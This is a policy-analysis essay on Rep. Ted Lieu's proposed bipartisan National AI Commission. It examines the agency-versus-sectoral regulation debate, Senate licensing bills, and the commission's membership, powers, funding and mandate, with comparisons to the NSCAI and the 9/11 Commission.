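Thierer also disagreed with Lieu about what Congress could pass. He thought one huge AI bill was likely to fail, and recommended separate bills on subjects with bipartisan support, such as data privacy and driverless cars. But smaller bills can fail too, and Congress had argued about online privacy for years without passing a general national law.

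Thierer quotes Obernolte's warning against rules that "stifle innovation by focusing on mechanisms instead of on outcomes". On this view, the government should act when a hiring program discriminates or a car is unsafe, and does not need special rules for the underlying software. Existing regulators are well placed to do this because they know what counts as harm in their own fields.

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses (Hendrix, 2023). Lieu's contrast between a smart toaster and a fast autonomous car reflected the same idea, but unlike IBM, he wanted one agency to make the rules.

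Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, supported creating a new agency at the same hearing. He accepted that existing agencies could respond in some ways. But he thought the risks were so numerous, and the technology so complicated and fast-moving, that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation to work on AI full time and coordinate the government's efforts. Regulating AI sector by sector works least well for the general-purpose models he had in mind, because the same model can give medical advice, write software and draft a job application, and no existing regulator is responsible for the model itself.

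A single AI agency would need to hire its own specialists in medicine, transport and finance, or depend on the agencies that already employ them. Anna Lenhart, a former technology adviser in the House, wrote in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* (2023) that online platforms have so many uses that assessing their risks takes expertise from across the federal government.

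In June 2026 the government restricted AI models without a dedicated agency, when a Commerce Department export control order led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu cited this as evidence that existing powers were inadequate. He wrote that officials had improvised with a trade law never meant for AI emergencies, and that they had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown.

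The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also complained about unclear standards. It wrote in July that the White House might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, though nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release. Cato saw this as a reason to avoid government vetting, whereas Lieu wanted Congress to write clearer powers into law. By then he was promoting a bill that would give those powers to the existing Department of Homeland Security.

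Lieu had already left more room for the sectoral approach. In the op-ed, he wanted the Commission to recommend how to structure an agency. In a summary of his AI work updated in February 2024, the Office of Representative Ted Lieu (2024) wrote that the Commission would advise on "any new regulatory body that may be necessary". A later article in The American Bazaar described him as favouring gradual rules for particular sectors.

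### Licences, large companies and capture

Even before ChatGPT, 52% of respondents in a January 2022 poll supported an FDA-like regulator that would approve certain AI systems before their release, according to a research paper quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*. The poll is limited evidence for Lieu's proposal, because people could support approval for certain systems without wanting one agency to regulate all AI.

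Approval or licensing can also reduce competition. Carpenter and Ezell note that smaller AI developers are less likely to have the money and staff to run the required tests and deal with a regulator. They also suggest that approval may work better in an industry with only a few large firms, because a regulator can keep track of them all. Licensing might therefore be easiest to run in the kind of market Buck feared, one dominated by a few large companies.

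Large companies were also asking for regulation, which made the case for an agency harder to make. At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said he could not recall big corporations ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. Bennet laughed when the podcast's host asked him about such requests, and said he saw television advertisements in Washington in which Facebook called for regulation. He added that he did not care whether Facebook's chief executive wanted it. A company's support for a rule is a reason to examine the details, but it does not make the rule bad.

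One way to protect new competitors is to require licences only from the largest companies. Lenhart describes the alternative of requiring approval for high-risk uses, such as hiring or facial recognition, whatever the company's size. Licensing by size is better for competition but can miss a small company with a dangerous product. Licensing by risk would cover that company, but could also keep a small company with a safe product out of the market if it could not afford the approval process.

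Agencies are also vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Bennet was aware of this but also wanted advice from people who understood the industry. His bill would have created an 18-member council to draft rules, with six representatives of digital platforms, six experts from public interest groups, universities and the like, and six technical specialists. The regulator's five commissioners would have made the final decisions, and the bill barred them from having a financial interest in companies they significantly regulated.

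Such a ban can stop commissioners from profiting from their decisions, but they would still depend on companies for information. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with banking, where government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and collect hundreds of indicators on each bank every quarter. AI developers face much less scrutiny and often hesitate to share information about their models. A new AI agency would have needed the legal power to obtain this information and enough experts to understand it.

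### The regulators proposed in the Senate

Lieu's Commission could only have made recommendations. In the same year, senators and the head of OpenAI proposed bodies with power over companies.

At the hearing on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported. Such an agency could have stopped a company from developing or releasing a powerful model. Altman also wanted independent audits and safety standards that included testing models for dangerous capabilities.

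The idea had support in both parties. The law firm Pillsbury counted the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who backed an AI agency at the hearing. In June the executive director of CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new organisation to check how people used AI and to license AI software.

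Two days after Altman's testimony, Bennet and Welch introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act. Bennet had first proposed it in 2022, and the new version dealt more explicitly with AI, according to Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023). The Federal Digital Platform Commission would have been a permanent regulator. The president would have appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. The commission could have made binding rules and investigated and fined companies. It could also have required the largest platforms to make their algorithms fair and transparent and to submit to audits.

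Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Graham introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act on 27 July. Their commission would also have been a regulator, sharing enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, according to *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023). Dominant platforms, defined by user numbers and sales, would have needed a licence to operate. Each year, three top executives at each company would have had to certify that it was following the rules. The commission could have revoked the licence for repeated and serious illegal conduct that the company had failed to address.

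Unlike FDA approval, this licence would have covered a company's whole platform and would not have required a safety trial for each new product. Smaller companies would not have needed one, though many would still have had to follow the bill's privacy rules and avoid designs likely to cause injury or discrimination.

Both bills were mainly about online platforms. They would have covered social media algorithms and probably some chatbots, but they were not designed for self-driving cars or police use of facial recognition, two of the main examples in Lieu's op-ed.

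In September Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework that came closer to Lieu's concerns. They proposed an independent oversight body to license developers of "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). The body could have audited applicants. People harmed by AI could have sued the companies responsible, the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *Oversight of AI*. But the framework was an outline for legislation, and Congress would still have had to decide which models were sophisticated or risky enough to need a licence.

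## Why the bill asked for a commission before an agency

Lieu gave two reasons for asking Congress to set up a commission first and decide on an agency later. In January 2023 he argued that a bill to create an agency could not pass. By June he was arguing mainly that Congress did not know enough about AI to say what it should regulate. Only the second reason would justify waiting if a majority already wanted a dedicated AI agency.

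### The missing votes

Lieu wrote in the op-ed that a leap from almost no regulation to "an entire federal agency would not pass Congress", and that the work had to "proceed in steps". He had already decided that the country needed an agency, and he wanted the Commission to help design it by recommending how to structure it, which types of AI to regulate and what standards to apply. Lieu would then introduce a second bill to create the agency, according to an article on his office's website.

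He did not explain his forecast, and some events that spring were evidence against it. Pillsbury noted that senators from both parties backed an AI agency at the Senate hearing on 16 May. But the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, responded to the hearing with a letter calling it "ill-advised to have one agency regulate all AI", just as it would be to have one agency regulate all human decisions. The letter appears in ITIF's *Spooked by ChatGPT, US Lawmakers Want to Create an AI Regulator* (2023).

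Only a few senators supported a dedicated AI agency, far short of the 60 votes usually needed, and Republicans controlled the House. Lieu's Republican partner, Buck, also opposed it. He said in FedScoop's *Reps. Buck and Lieu*, a pair of interviews from soon after the bill's introduction, that he was "not in favor of one agency with one commission". Lieu would probably have lost him as a sponsor if the bill had created the agency.

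Even the commission, the weaker proposal, had uncertain support. *The National AI Commission Act*, a briefing from the law firm Mintz (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2023), reported no sign by early July that House leaders backed the Commission bill. An agency with power over companies would have had more trouble winning support than a temporary advisory body, so Lieu's forecast was probably right.

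### What Congress did not know

On 22 June, two days after introducing the bill, Lieu and Buck discussed it at Georgetown Law. Lieu said innovation was happening so quickly that he was "not sure we could even define" AI if Congress decided to regulate it right away. He added, "We wouldn't even know what we're regulating." The Commission bill does not define AI.

This argument can be reconciled with the op-ed, in which Lieu used the FDA to show that Congress could regulate something it did not fully understand. Congress can leave it to the FDA's scientists to find out how a molecule affects the body, but it still has to tell the agency to regulate medicines. In June Lieu doubted that Congress could define what an AI law should cover. A law on every product containing AI would cover his smart toaster, while one written around the chatbots of 2023 might miss whatever came next.

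One thing members lacked was basic knowledge of AI. On 1 February Lieu said Congress had no consensus on AI because many people did not understand what it could do, MeriTalk reported. In May dozens of lawmakers attended a private dinner with OpenAI's Sam Altman. Lieu said it was clear that night that a number of members "had never seen generative AI before", according to The Washington Post's *Lawmakers propose 'blue-ribbon' AI commission* (2023). He thought members could legislate without knowing exactly how the algorithms worked, provided they understood what the algorithms produced and might do.

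Lieu was also unsure how AI would develop. At an Amazon Web Services conference in June, he said he had thought a lot about where AI was going and concluded, "I have no idea", MeriTalk reported. He compared AI to the steam engine, but said that in a few years it would be more like "a supersonic jet engine with a personality".

A commission could have taught members of Congress what a chatbot does, but it could not have predicted with much confidence what AI would be able to do three years later. If uncertainty about the future is a reason to wait, Congress would still have had that reason after the Commission reported.

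Lieu had earlier cited the difficulty of correcting a law as a reason to create an agency, including in Lemonada Media's *Andy Talks to ChatGPT, a Congressman, and an Expert about AI*, a podcast recorded soon after the op-ed. At the June conference he cited it as a reason for caution. If Congress got a law wrong, it would need another law to correct it, so "we want to be careful about how we proceed", he said in Nextgov's *Congress is ‘in learning mode’ about AI, lawmakers say* (2023). Both arguments are reasonable. Congress would have to pass a law to create the agency, and it could get the agency's powers or scope wrong.

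Members could also have learned about AI from expert briefings, but Lieu preferred a commission because it would be more transparent. The Senate was planning three such briefings that summer. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told the same conference that two would be closed to cameras and reporters so that senators could be frank, and that the third would be classified. At Georgetown, Lieu said that with a commission the public and Congress would be able to see the best ideas and have experts vet them, and that Congress could then adopt, reject or modify the recommendations.

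The bill did not guarantee this transparency. It required the Commission to send its reports to Congress and the president, but did not require it to publish them or to meet in public.

### How the request changed between January and June

In the op-ed, Lieu called for a "nonpartisan" commission, but he soon changed the word, speaking of a "bipartisan commission" on the podcast and at the event on 1 February. In June, he promised that it would be "equally bipartisan", according to FedScoop's *Bill to create bipartisan commission on regulating AI expected later this month*. Members' parties are not supposed to matter in a nonpartisan body, whereas the bill would have had each party choose ten of the 20 members. Guaranteeing Republicans half the seats made it easier for them to support a commission that a Democrat had proposed.

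Lieu also changed the Commission's proposed task. In January, he wanted it to advise on how to structure a federal agency. The bill introduced in the House in June would have directed it to recommend "any governmental structures that may be needed" to oversee and regulate AI, and to consider whether a single structure could oversee powerful general-purpose systems.

A dedicated AI agency was now one of several options the Commission could recommend, along with a small office to coordinate existing regulators, or more staff and powers for those regulators. The words "may be needed" even allowed it to decide that the government needed no new structure. Sokler and colleagues report that Lieu and Buck left this open on purpose. Lieu told the Georgetown audience that there were "a variety of different ways" to enforce an AI law.

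The change was gradual. On the podcast Lieu still thought the country would ultimately need "some sort of federal agency", but he already described the Commission's task more broadly, as advising Congress on how to regulate AI. In June he told FedScoop that existing federal agencies needed more regulators who understood the technology. Buck's opposition to a single agency may explain the bill's wording, but Lieu had begun using broader language months before they introduced it, so he may also have become less certain that an agency was the right answer.

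The Commission could have advised against a new agency, but the sponsors instructed it to recommend "a comprehensive, binding regulatory framework" in its final report.

Lieu does not appear to have changed the planned membership in the same way. His op-ed gave no numbers, but *There's a Lot We Don't Know*, The New Republic's interview with him, describes the same commission as the bill. In the interview, the Senate and the House each appoint six members and the president appoints eight. The bill also gave the president eight appointments, and it divided each chamber's six by party, with three for each party's leader.

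### Buck's different reasons

Buck opposed a single AI agency, whether Congress created it immediately or after two years of study. He told FedScoop that such an agency was "too easy to be captured by an outside group" and that oversight should be dispersed within the government. In January, Lieu saw the Commission as a step towards an agency, but Buck could support it as a chance for experts to recommend something else.

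Buck agreed with Google on this question. OpenAI and Microsoft favoured a single regulator, while Google wanted to divide the work among agencies, which its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called a "hub-and-spoke model". Buck was an unlikely ally because he had spent the previous two years as the top Republican on the House antitrust subcommittee, where he worked on bipartisan plans to rein in Google and other large technology companies. He told FedScoop that he did not want "a Google in the AI space" and hoped for five or six major competitors in generative AI.

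Buck and Lieu also disagreed about what the rules should say. Lieu strongly supported the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that included protection against discrimination by algorithms. Buck thought parts of the blueprint were worth saving, but complained that it had "some woke items" that would not win bipartisan support. Lieu criticised the European Union's proposed AI Act because he understood that it would discourage AI from analysing human emotions, an idea he called "really stupid". At Georgetown he said that the Commission would give the country time to see how well the European law worked and copy any good parts.

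The two men could sponsor the Commission bill together without settling these disagreements. They would have had to confront at least some of them in a bill that set up a regulator or wrote the rules.

Lieu and Buck also differed on how fast Congress should move. In the op-ed, Lieu complained that Congress had been slow to react to technology and offered an agency as a faster alternative. Buck told Fox News that Congress "is intended to act slow" because people did not want laws affecting the whole country to pass overnight. He thought a commission would help Congress deliberate, though he also said Congress was already behind on AI.

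Buck therefore wanted Congress to pass the bill "very quickly" and then take its time choosing the right members. But the bill gave the president and party leaders only 45 days after it became law to appoint them. He also wanted the Commission to last long enough to see some results of new laws and regulations. Under the bill it would have closed after about two years, so it could have seen those results only if Congress and the agencies had acted before then.

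### What the supporters agreed on

Rep. Ted Lieu's office published endorsements from people who wanted different things. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute called setting up "a centralized authority to oversee advanced AI systems" a critical step. Jason Oxman, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, did not commit himself to any regulation and praised policymakers for "fully understanding AI technology before considering how it might be regulated".

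Oxman's description did not quite match the bill, which required the Commission to recommend binding rules as well as study the technology. But his association could support the bill at little risk, because companies could still lobby against any recommendations they disliked. He also welcomed the chance to bring "the tech industry to the table".

Most of the other supporters wanted rules. Michael Karanicolas of the University of California, Los Angeles, asked for "binding legal and ethical guardrails". Susan Gonzales of AIandYou.org thought the Commission would "accelerate the guardrails" needed to protect students, workers and the elderly. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, wanted recommendations for regulation that would keep AI in line with democratic values.

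Gary Marcus, who had called for an agency at the Senate hearing, and Lisa Gilbert of the consumer group Public Citizen both mentioned a possible new agency, but neither made it a condition of their support. Marcus particularly valued the Commission's independence, which he thought was vital for finding a middle course between no regulation and rules that would protect established companies and stifle innovation.

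Most of the supporters wanted some form of regulation, so their endorsements show more than a shared wish to put off the decision. But the endorsements do not show that the supporters agreed on who should regulate AI or how strict the rules should be. A supporter of the Commission might easily have opposed its recommendations, and Karanicolas wrote that "the real test will come with the Commission's findings". Lieu's office also chose which endorsements to publish, so the published ones are weak evidence of how many companies or advocacy groups supported the bill.

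### The objection that a commission would cause delay

Sarah T. Roberts, a UCLA professor who studies AI, backed the bill but worried about time, telling Selvin, "It's so late in the game." She also feared that the Commission would be "too beholden to industry". While the Commission studied AI, companies could release more powerful systems and people could come to depend on them, which would make strict rules harder to introduce. A commission can also give reluctant members of Congress an excuse to do nothing until it finishes.

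The sponsors tried to answer this objection in section 2 of the bill, which stated that the act was not intended to preclude any AI legislation Congress considered necessary before the reports came out. This was only a statement of opinion, and Congress did not need it, because an advisory commission cannot stop Congress from passing laws. At most, members who wanted to act sooner could have quoted it to colleagues who told them to wait.

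Lieu told The Washington Post that it would be "prudent" to hold off on "overarching legislation" on AI until the Commission could weigh in. In the meantime, he said, Congress could legislate in "discrete areas" such as national security, where he and Buck had already introduced their nuclear launch bill. He told Selvin in an interview later that year, "Nothing precludes us from passing regulation in the meantime." His approach would therefore have delayed a general AI law and probably any dedicated agency.

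The bill also required the Commission to include "proposals for any urgent regulatory or enforcement actions" in its interim report, due six months after the appointment of all its members. This was a more practical answer to the objection, because existing agencies might have been able to act on some of the proposals without waiting for a new law. But the agencies would have been free to ignore the proposals, and six months was a long time to wait for urgent ones.

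Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, another of the bill's supporters, wrote that Congress needed to act on AI "today" while the Commission worked on strategies for the next decade.

Some lawmakers were already trying to pass specific rules. Sokler and colleagues cite Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who had introduced a bill that June to require disclosure of AI-generated material, and thought his approach could complement Lieu's. Congress could require disclosure without first deciding whether it needed an agency, and such a rule would fit Lieu's idea of acting in discrete areas. But it would have done nothing about faulty self-driving cars or police use of facial recognition. Those would have required more bills, and the need for so many separate bills had led Lieu to propose an agency.

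A year of study could have delayed useful protections if Congress had been close to passing a general AI law. But if Lieu was right that an agency had no chance in 2023, the Commission could have done its work during a period when Congress wasn't going to act anyway. Later events fit the second possibility better. Congress never created the Commission, so nobody had to wait for its reports, yet in July 2026 Lieu was still saying that Americans were fed up with what they saw as "a lack of action in Congress" on AI, according to an article from his office.

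## Who would have sat on the commission and what powers it would have had

The Commission would have had 20 members, ten for each party, and very little power. Federal agencies would have had to answer its requests for information, but it could not have forced an official or a company to testify. The bill also set aside no money for it.

### Ten members for each party

President Biden would have appointed eight members after consulting the relevant cabinet secretaries. He could have chosen four of them freely. For the other four, the top Republican in each chamber would have sent him a list of five names, and he would have had to pick two people from each list. The top Democrat and the top Republican in each chamber would also have appointed three members each, after consulting committee leaders from their own party. With the office-holders of June 2023, the result would have been:

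| Who would have chosen | Democratic side | Republican side |
|---|---|---|
| President Joe Biden, freely | 4 | |
| Biden, from the Republican leaders' lists | | 4 |
| Hakeem Jeffries, House minority leader | 3 | |
| Chuck Schumer, Senate majority leader | 3 | |
| Kevin McCarthy, Speaker of the House | | 3 |
| Mitch McConnell, Senate minority leader | | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Sokler and colleagues presume that the lists were meant to keep the split even. Without them, Biden and the two Democratic leaders would have chosen 14 of the 20 members. The bill assigned the lists to the party "opposite the Administration", so Democrats would have written them under a Republican president.

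The lists would have given Republicans less control than their direct appointments, because Biden could have picked the two people he found easiest to work with from the five names on each list. McCarthy and McConnell could have guarded against this by listing only people they trusted.

The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives balanced appointments between the parties but did not require balance in the members' own party affiliations. A Democratic leader could have appointed a scientist who belonged to no party. This avoided a problem that Straus (2022) describes in *Designing Congressional Commissions*, a Congressional Research Service report: laws that limit how many members can come from one party are hard to enforce because some people have no official party affiliation.

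A change of president could have upset the balance between the parties. The bill provided only that vacancies would be filled in the same way as the original appointments. If a commissioner Biden had chosen freely had resigned after January 2025, President Trump might have claimed the seat and given Republicans an 11th appointee. Democrats could have replied that the bill guaranteed each party ten appointees.

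A 20-member commission is fairly large. The 168 commissions Straus studied, which Congress created between 1989 and 2020, had between five and 33 members. A large commission can represent more interests, which may help its recommendations pass, but a small one can meet and write a report more easily.

Sharing the appointments among five people would have given more leaders a stake in the Commission's success, but it would also have let any of them delay its work. The bill set no penalty for missing the 45-day deadline for appointments or the 60-day deadline for a first meeting. The report deadlines depended on all 20 members being in place, so one leader could have delayed them by leaving a seat empty.

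### The four backgrounds

Every member needed a "demonstrated background" in at least one of four fields:

- computer science or technical work on AI
- civil society, a field that covered ethics, creative work, civil liberties and constitutional questions
- industry or workforce matters
- government, with national security work counting towards this field

Lieu told the Georgetown audience that the sponsors had deliberately kept these categories broad. Sokler and colleagues report that he wanted to give the president and party leaders "wide discretion" to find the right balance, and that he admitted this required "a level of trust".

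The main safeguard was a rule that no single background could make up a majority of the 20 members, which limited each background to ten. But many people who work on AI have several backgrounds. A computer scientist who had worked at Google and then at the Defense Department would fit three of the four categories, and the bill did not say whether she would count toward the limit for each.

If a member counted under every field in her background, the rule would have been quite strict. Four limits of ten allow 40 entries, so members could have averaged no more than two backgrounds each. If she counted only under her main field, the leaders could have classified people however suited them. A commission full of former technology executives might then have passed as a mixture of technical experts, industry figures and former officials.

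The bill also set no minimum number of members from any field, so ten people from industry and ten from government would have satisfied it, with no expert on civil liberties. It therefore did little to address UCLA professor Sarah T. Roberts's fear that the Commission would be too close to industry. By contrast, the law that created the Commission on Long-Term Care required it to include people representing patients, older adults, family carers, care workers and insurers, among others.

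The bill also did not say who would enforce the limit on former officials or whose appointee would have to leave if the total was too high. Even if each leader had made reasonable choices, the 20 members could have included 11 former officials, which would have exceeded the limit. Straus warns that vague qualifications can be difficult or impossible to enforce.

The sponsors did not include a rule on conflicts of interest. Such conflicts had caused trouble for the 9/11 Commission. Its first chairman, Henry Kissinger, and vice chairman, George Mitchell, both resigned within a month, according to *Birth of the 9/11 Commission*, a History channel article. Mitchell did not want to cut ties with his law firm.

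The people with the most technical knowledge of AI often have a financial interest in it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), and its other members included senior technology executives, as AIwire reported in *U.S. Moves to Get AI House in Order* (2019).

The bill did not mention pay or travel expenses. According to Straus, most commissions do not pay their members, but almost all cover their travel costs. Without travel reimbursement, people from large companies and universities would have found it easier to serve than people from small advocacy groups.

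### Two co-chairs and an even vote

The members would have elected one Democratic appointee and one Republican appointee as co-chairs. It is unclear whether all 20 members would have voted for both or each side would have chosen its own. Straus thinks a single chair may be more efficient when members disagree, while co-chairs can give both sides more of a stake in the result.

The bill contained no voting rule, no quorum (the number of members who must be present to do business) and no way to break a tie. Such bills often omit voting rules, and the commissions they create generally decide by simple majority. Under that rule, if all 20 members had voted, a recommendation would have needed 11 votes, so at least one member would have had to vote with the other party's appointees.

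Most commission laws set a quorum, usually a majority of the members, but the commission bill did not. Without one, the side with better attendance could have passed a recommendation at a nearly empty meeting. The Commission could have adopted its own rules to prevent this, but both sides would have had to agree on them.

An even split might have made it hard to decide whether the country needed a dedicated AI agency, a question on which Lieu and Buck disagreed. Straus notes that when a subject is controversial, equal numbers of appointees can leave neither side with a majority. Members might also have avoided a tie by agreeing on something too vague to be useful.

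The commission could still have reached agreement. The 9/11 Commission also had equal numbers from each side, and all ten members agreed to its final report. Needing 11 votes out of 20 is also a modest requirement. Congress once set a higher threshold for a commission on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, which could include only recommendations that 11 of its 17 members supported.

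### Requests for information

The bill would have required federal agencies to give the Commission information, estimates, statistics and other materials on request, as far as other laws allowed. This would have helped it review how the government already regulated AI. Straus found that Congress often gives commissions this right, but usually with no way to enforce it. Agencies could have answered late or incompletely, as many seem to have done when the White House asked them in 2020 to list their powers over AI.

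If the Commission could not get testimony or documents it needed, its only remedy would have been to notify the relevant congressional committees and "appropriate investigative authorities". Congress wrote a matching clause in 2008 for a commission on wartime contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Notifying the committees could have helped, because they can issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or produce documents), but only if their leaders were willing to use that power.

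Companies would have had no duty to give the Commission anything, so it would have had to rely on what they chose to share about, for example, how OpenAI trained its models, what its safety tests had found, or how often a carmaker's software had failed. If a company refused a request, the Commission could arguably have told a committee, since the clause on missing documents was not limited to agencies.

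The commission would not have had subpoena power, which was normal. Straus lists only 12 commissions that had it between 1989 and 2021. Some members of Congress worry that unelected commissioners might misuse it or use it for political purposes.

Congress limited this risk in the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* (U.S. Congress, 2002), which created the 9/11 Commission. The commission could issue a subpoena only if its chairman and vice chairman agreed or six of its ten members voted for it. A federal court could order a witness to comply and punish a refusal as contempt. Lieu and Buck could have copied this arrangement for a commission with two co-chairs.

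A commission that advises on policy usually needs subpoena power less than one that investigates a disaster, because it can learn a lot from published research and willing witnesses. But Congress gave that power to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which worked on a strategy against cyberattacks. There was a good argument for giving it to an AI commission too, since a few companies held much of the evidence about the most advanced models.

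The bill did not expressly authorise hearings, though most commission laws do. The Commission could probably still have heard willing witnesses. The general law requiring advisory committees to hold open meetings probably would not have applied, because it covers bodies that advise the executive branch and the sponsors placed the Commission in the legislative branch. Congress had exempted the 9/11 Commission from that law but told it to hold public hearings where appropriate and release public versions of its reports.

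### Staff and money

The Commission could have appointed a staff director and as many other employees as it needed. It could also have borrowed federal employees, who would have kept their rights and status at their own agencies. The bill did not specify whether the Commission would have had to reimburse the agencies for their time. Straus notes that agencies may be more willing to lend people if someone else covers the cost.

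Staff borrowed from agencies such as NIST could have brought useful knowledge. But the Commission was supposed to judge how well agencies handled AI, so some of these employees might have had to assess their own employers. Congress avoided this problem for commissions on space accidents by barring NASA from lending them staff.

Agencies could also have refused to lend anyone, because the bill only permitted them to lend employees. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding a Congressional Advisory Commission* (2026) describes a dispute over the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had ordered agencies to provide with staff, office space and computer facilities. The Justice Department advised agencies to treat the order as optional, because the commission belonged to the legislative branch and Congress has limited power to take over the executive's staff and property. The same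 argument would have applied to Lieu's Commission even if the bill had required agencies to lend employees.

Congress usually funds a commission in two steps. It authorises spending in the law that creates the commission, often naming an amount, and then provides the money in a separate appropriations act. The Commission bill did not authorise spending. Congress could still have provided money later, but the bill did not indicate how much the Commission needed or which agency might pay if the money came late.

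The Commission probably could not have relied on private donations, because federal bodies generally cannot keep gifts unless a law allows it, and the bill did not. This would have kept the Commission from depending on AI companies for money or free computing, but it also made public funding more important. Based on the spending the Congressional Research Service reports for earlier commissions, Lieu's Commission would probably have needed at least a few million dollars for its 20 members and two years of work.

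The Afghanistan War Commission needed more than a year to arrange access to funds that Congress had already approved. It postponed its first official meeting so that its deadlines would not start running in the meantime. Lieu's Commission could not have delayed its deadlines this way, because they ran from the last appointment and its first meeting was due 60 days after the bill became law. A similar wait for funds could have used up the whole year it had to produce its final report.

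### The NSCAI and the 9/11 Commission

Congress had treated two earlier commissions more generously:

| | NSCAI | 9/11 Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence authorisation act for 2019, signed in August 2018 | Intelligence authorisation act for 2003, signed in November 2002 |
| Size | 15 members | 10 members |
| Appointments | 12 by members of Congress, two by the defence secretary, one by the commerce secretary | Chairman by the president, vice chairman by the Democratic leader in the Senate, two members by each of four party leaders |
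| Funding | $10 million to start | Up to $3 million to start, more than $10 million in total |
| Subpoena power | No | Yes |
| Recommendations enacted | At least 19 in the defence act for 2021, and some in later acts | Several major ones in 2004, and more in 2007 |

The NSCAI is the closer precedent, because it also studied AI and had no subpoena power. Its appointments, which HSToday breaks down, did not have to be split evenly between the parties. *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Congress), the section of the defence act that set up the commission, placed it in the executive branch. Its legal status let it ask any federal agency for staff without paying for them. Congress later let it accept gifts of goods and services, but not money.

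The NSCAI also worked closely with the people who could act on its advice. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included draft legislative language that members of Congress could put into a bill. A former spokesperson told The Batch that lawmakers had included 19 of the NSCAI's recommendations in the defence act for 2021 (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*). That act became law in January 2021, two months before the NSCAI delivered its final report.

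Its executive director told Defense Daily that it then planned to spend six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon to carry out the report's main proposals. The next year's defence act required reports and briefings on what the Defense Department was doing about those proposals (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*).

The count of 19 comes from someone who had worked for the commission, and it does not measure how important each recommendation was. The recommendations included training HR staff to recruit people with AI skills and paying for AI research outside defence. Such measures are easier to pass than the binding rules for private companies that Lieu's Commission would have had to recommend.

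The 9/11 Commission persuaded Congress to make larger changes. In 2004, Congress created a director of national intelligence to oversee the country's spy agencies, one of the commission's main recommendations, and in 2007 it passed a second law to carry out others. This supports the idea that a commission can lead to a new government body. But like the 1938 drug law, these changes followed a disaster, in this case attacks that had killed almost 3,000 people.

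## What the commission would have studied and when it would have reported

The Commission would have reviewed how federal agencies oversaw AI, recommended who should oversee it in future, and worked out rules that became stricter as the risk increased. It would have had about a year for this work and another year to revise its advice. Its duties mostly concerned uses of AI, such as hiring or driving, and only one clause covered powerful general-purpose systems.

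### Three aims

Section 3(g) of the bill introduced in the House begins with three general aims. The Commission would have had to work to ensure that "through regulation" the United States reduced the risks and possible harms of AI, protected its lead in AI innovation, and took a leading role in setting long-term "guardrails" to keep AI aligned with "values shared by all Americans". This wording would have let the Commission recommend light rules but made it hard to advise against regulation altogether.

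The sponsors did not rank these aims, which can conflict. For example, a rule that companies must test a model for several months before release may prevent harm, but it also gives foreign competitors time to catch up. At Georgetown, Buck put more weight on innovation. According to Sokler and colleagues, he said private companies would "figure out how to innovate" and lawmakers only had to make sure the results did not infringe on people's rights. He also wanted the country to stay ahead of the rest of the world, partly because he expected it to use AI to "counter the evil" from abroad and at home.

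The third aim was the vaguest. AI researchers usually call a system aligned if it reliably pursues the goals people intend. The sponsors applied the word to the values of a whole country without listing any. Lieu and Buck had already disagreed about the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so 20 commissioners might have struggled to name shared values more specific than safety or freedom.

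### The review of federal agencies

The Commission would have had to review how oversight of AI was spread across federal agencies, whether those agencies had the capacity for it, and whether their approaches were consistent. For hiring software, it might have asked which agencies could act against discrimination, whether they employed anyone who could examine the software, and whether they judged a biased hiring program the same way financial regulators judged a biased lending program.

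The review would have covered only the federal government. The sponsors did not ask the Commission to study state laws or to advise on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption can affect whether a company that sells hiring software nationwide must follow a single set of rules or different rules in each state.

After the review, the Commission would have had to recommend any new structures the government needed. Lieu discussed the options on 14 September 2023 at an online event held by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which published the transcript as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The moderator, the economist Anton Korinek, who had argued for an AI agency for more than two years, asked Lieu about its benefits. Lieu explained why regulators would write detailed rules better than Congress. He had proposed a single agency in January, but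 he now said he was "agnostic" about whether to have one agency like the FDA or to give, for example, eight existing agencies more power over AI in their own fields. He wanted experts to give reasons for choosing one approach over the other.

### Risk tiers and the EU AI Act

The Commission's last duty would have been to develop a "binding risk-based approach" to AI applications. It would have identified applications with "unacceptable risks, high or limited risks, and minimal risks". In practice, it would have proposed rules for Congress to enact.

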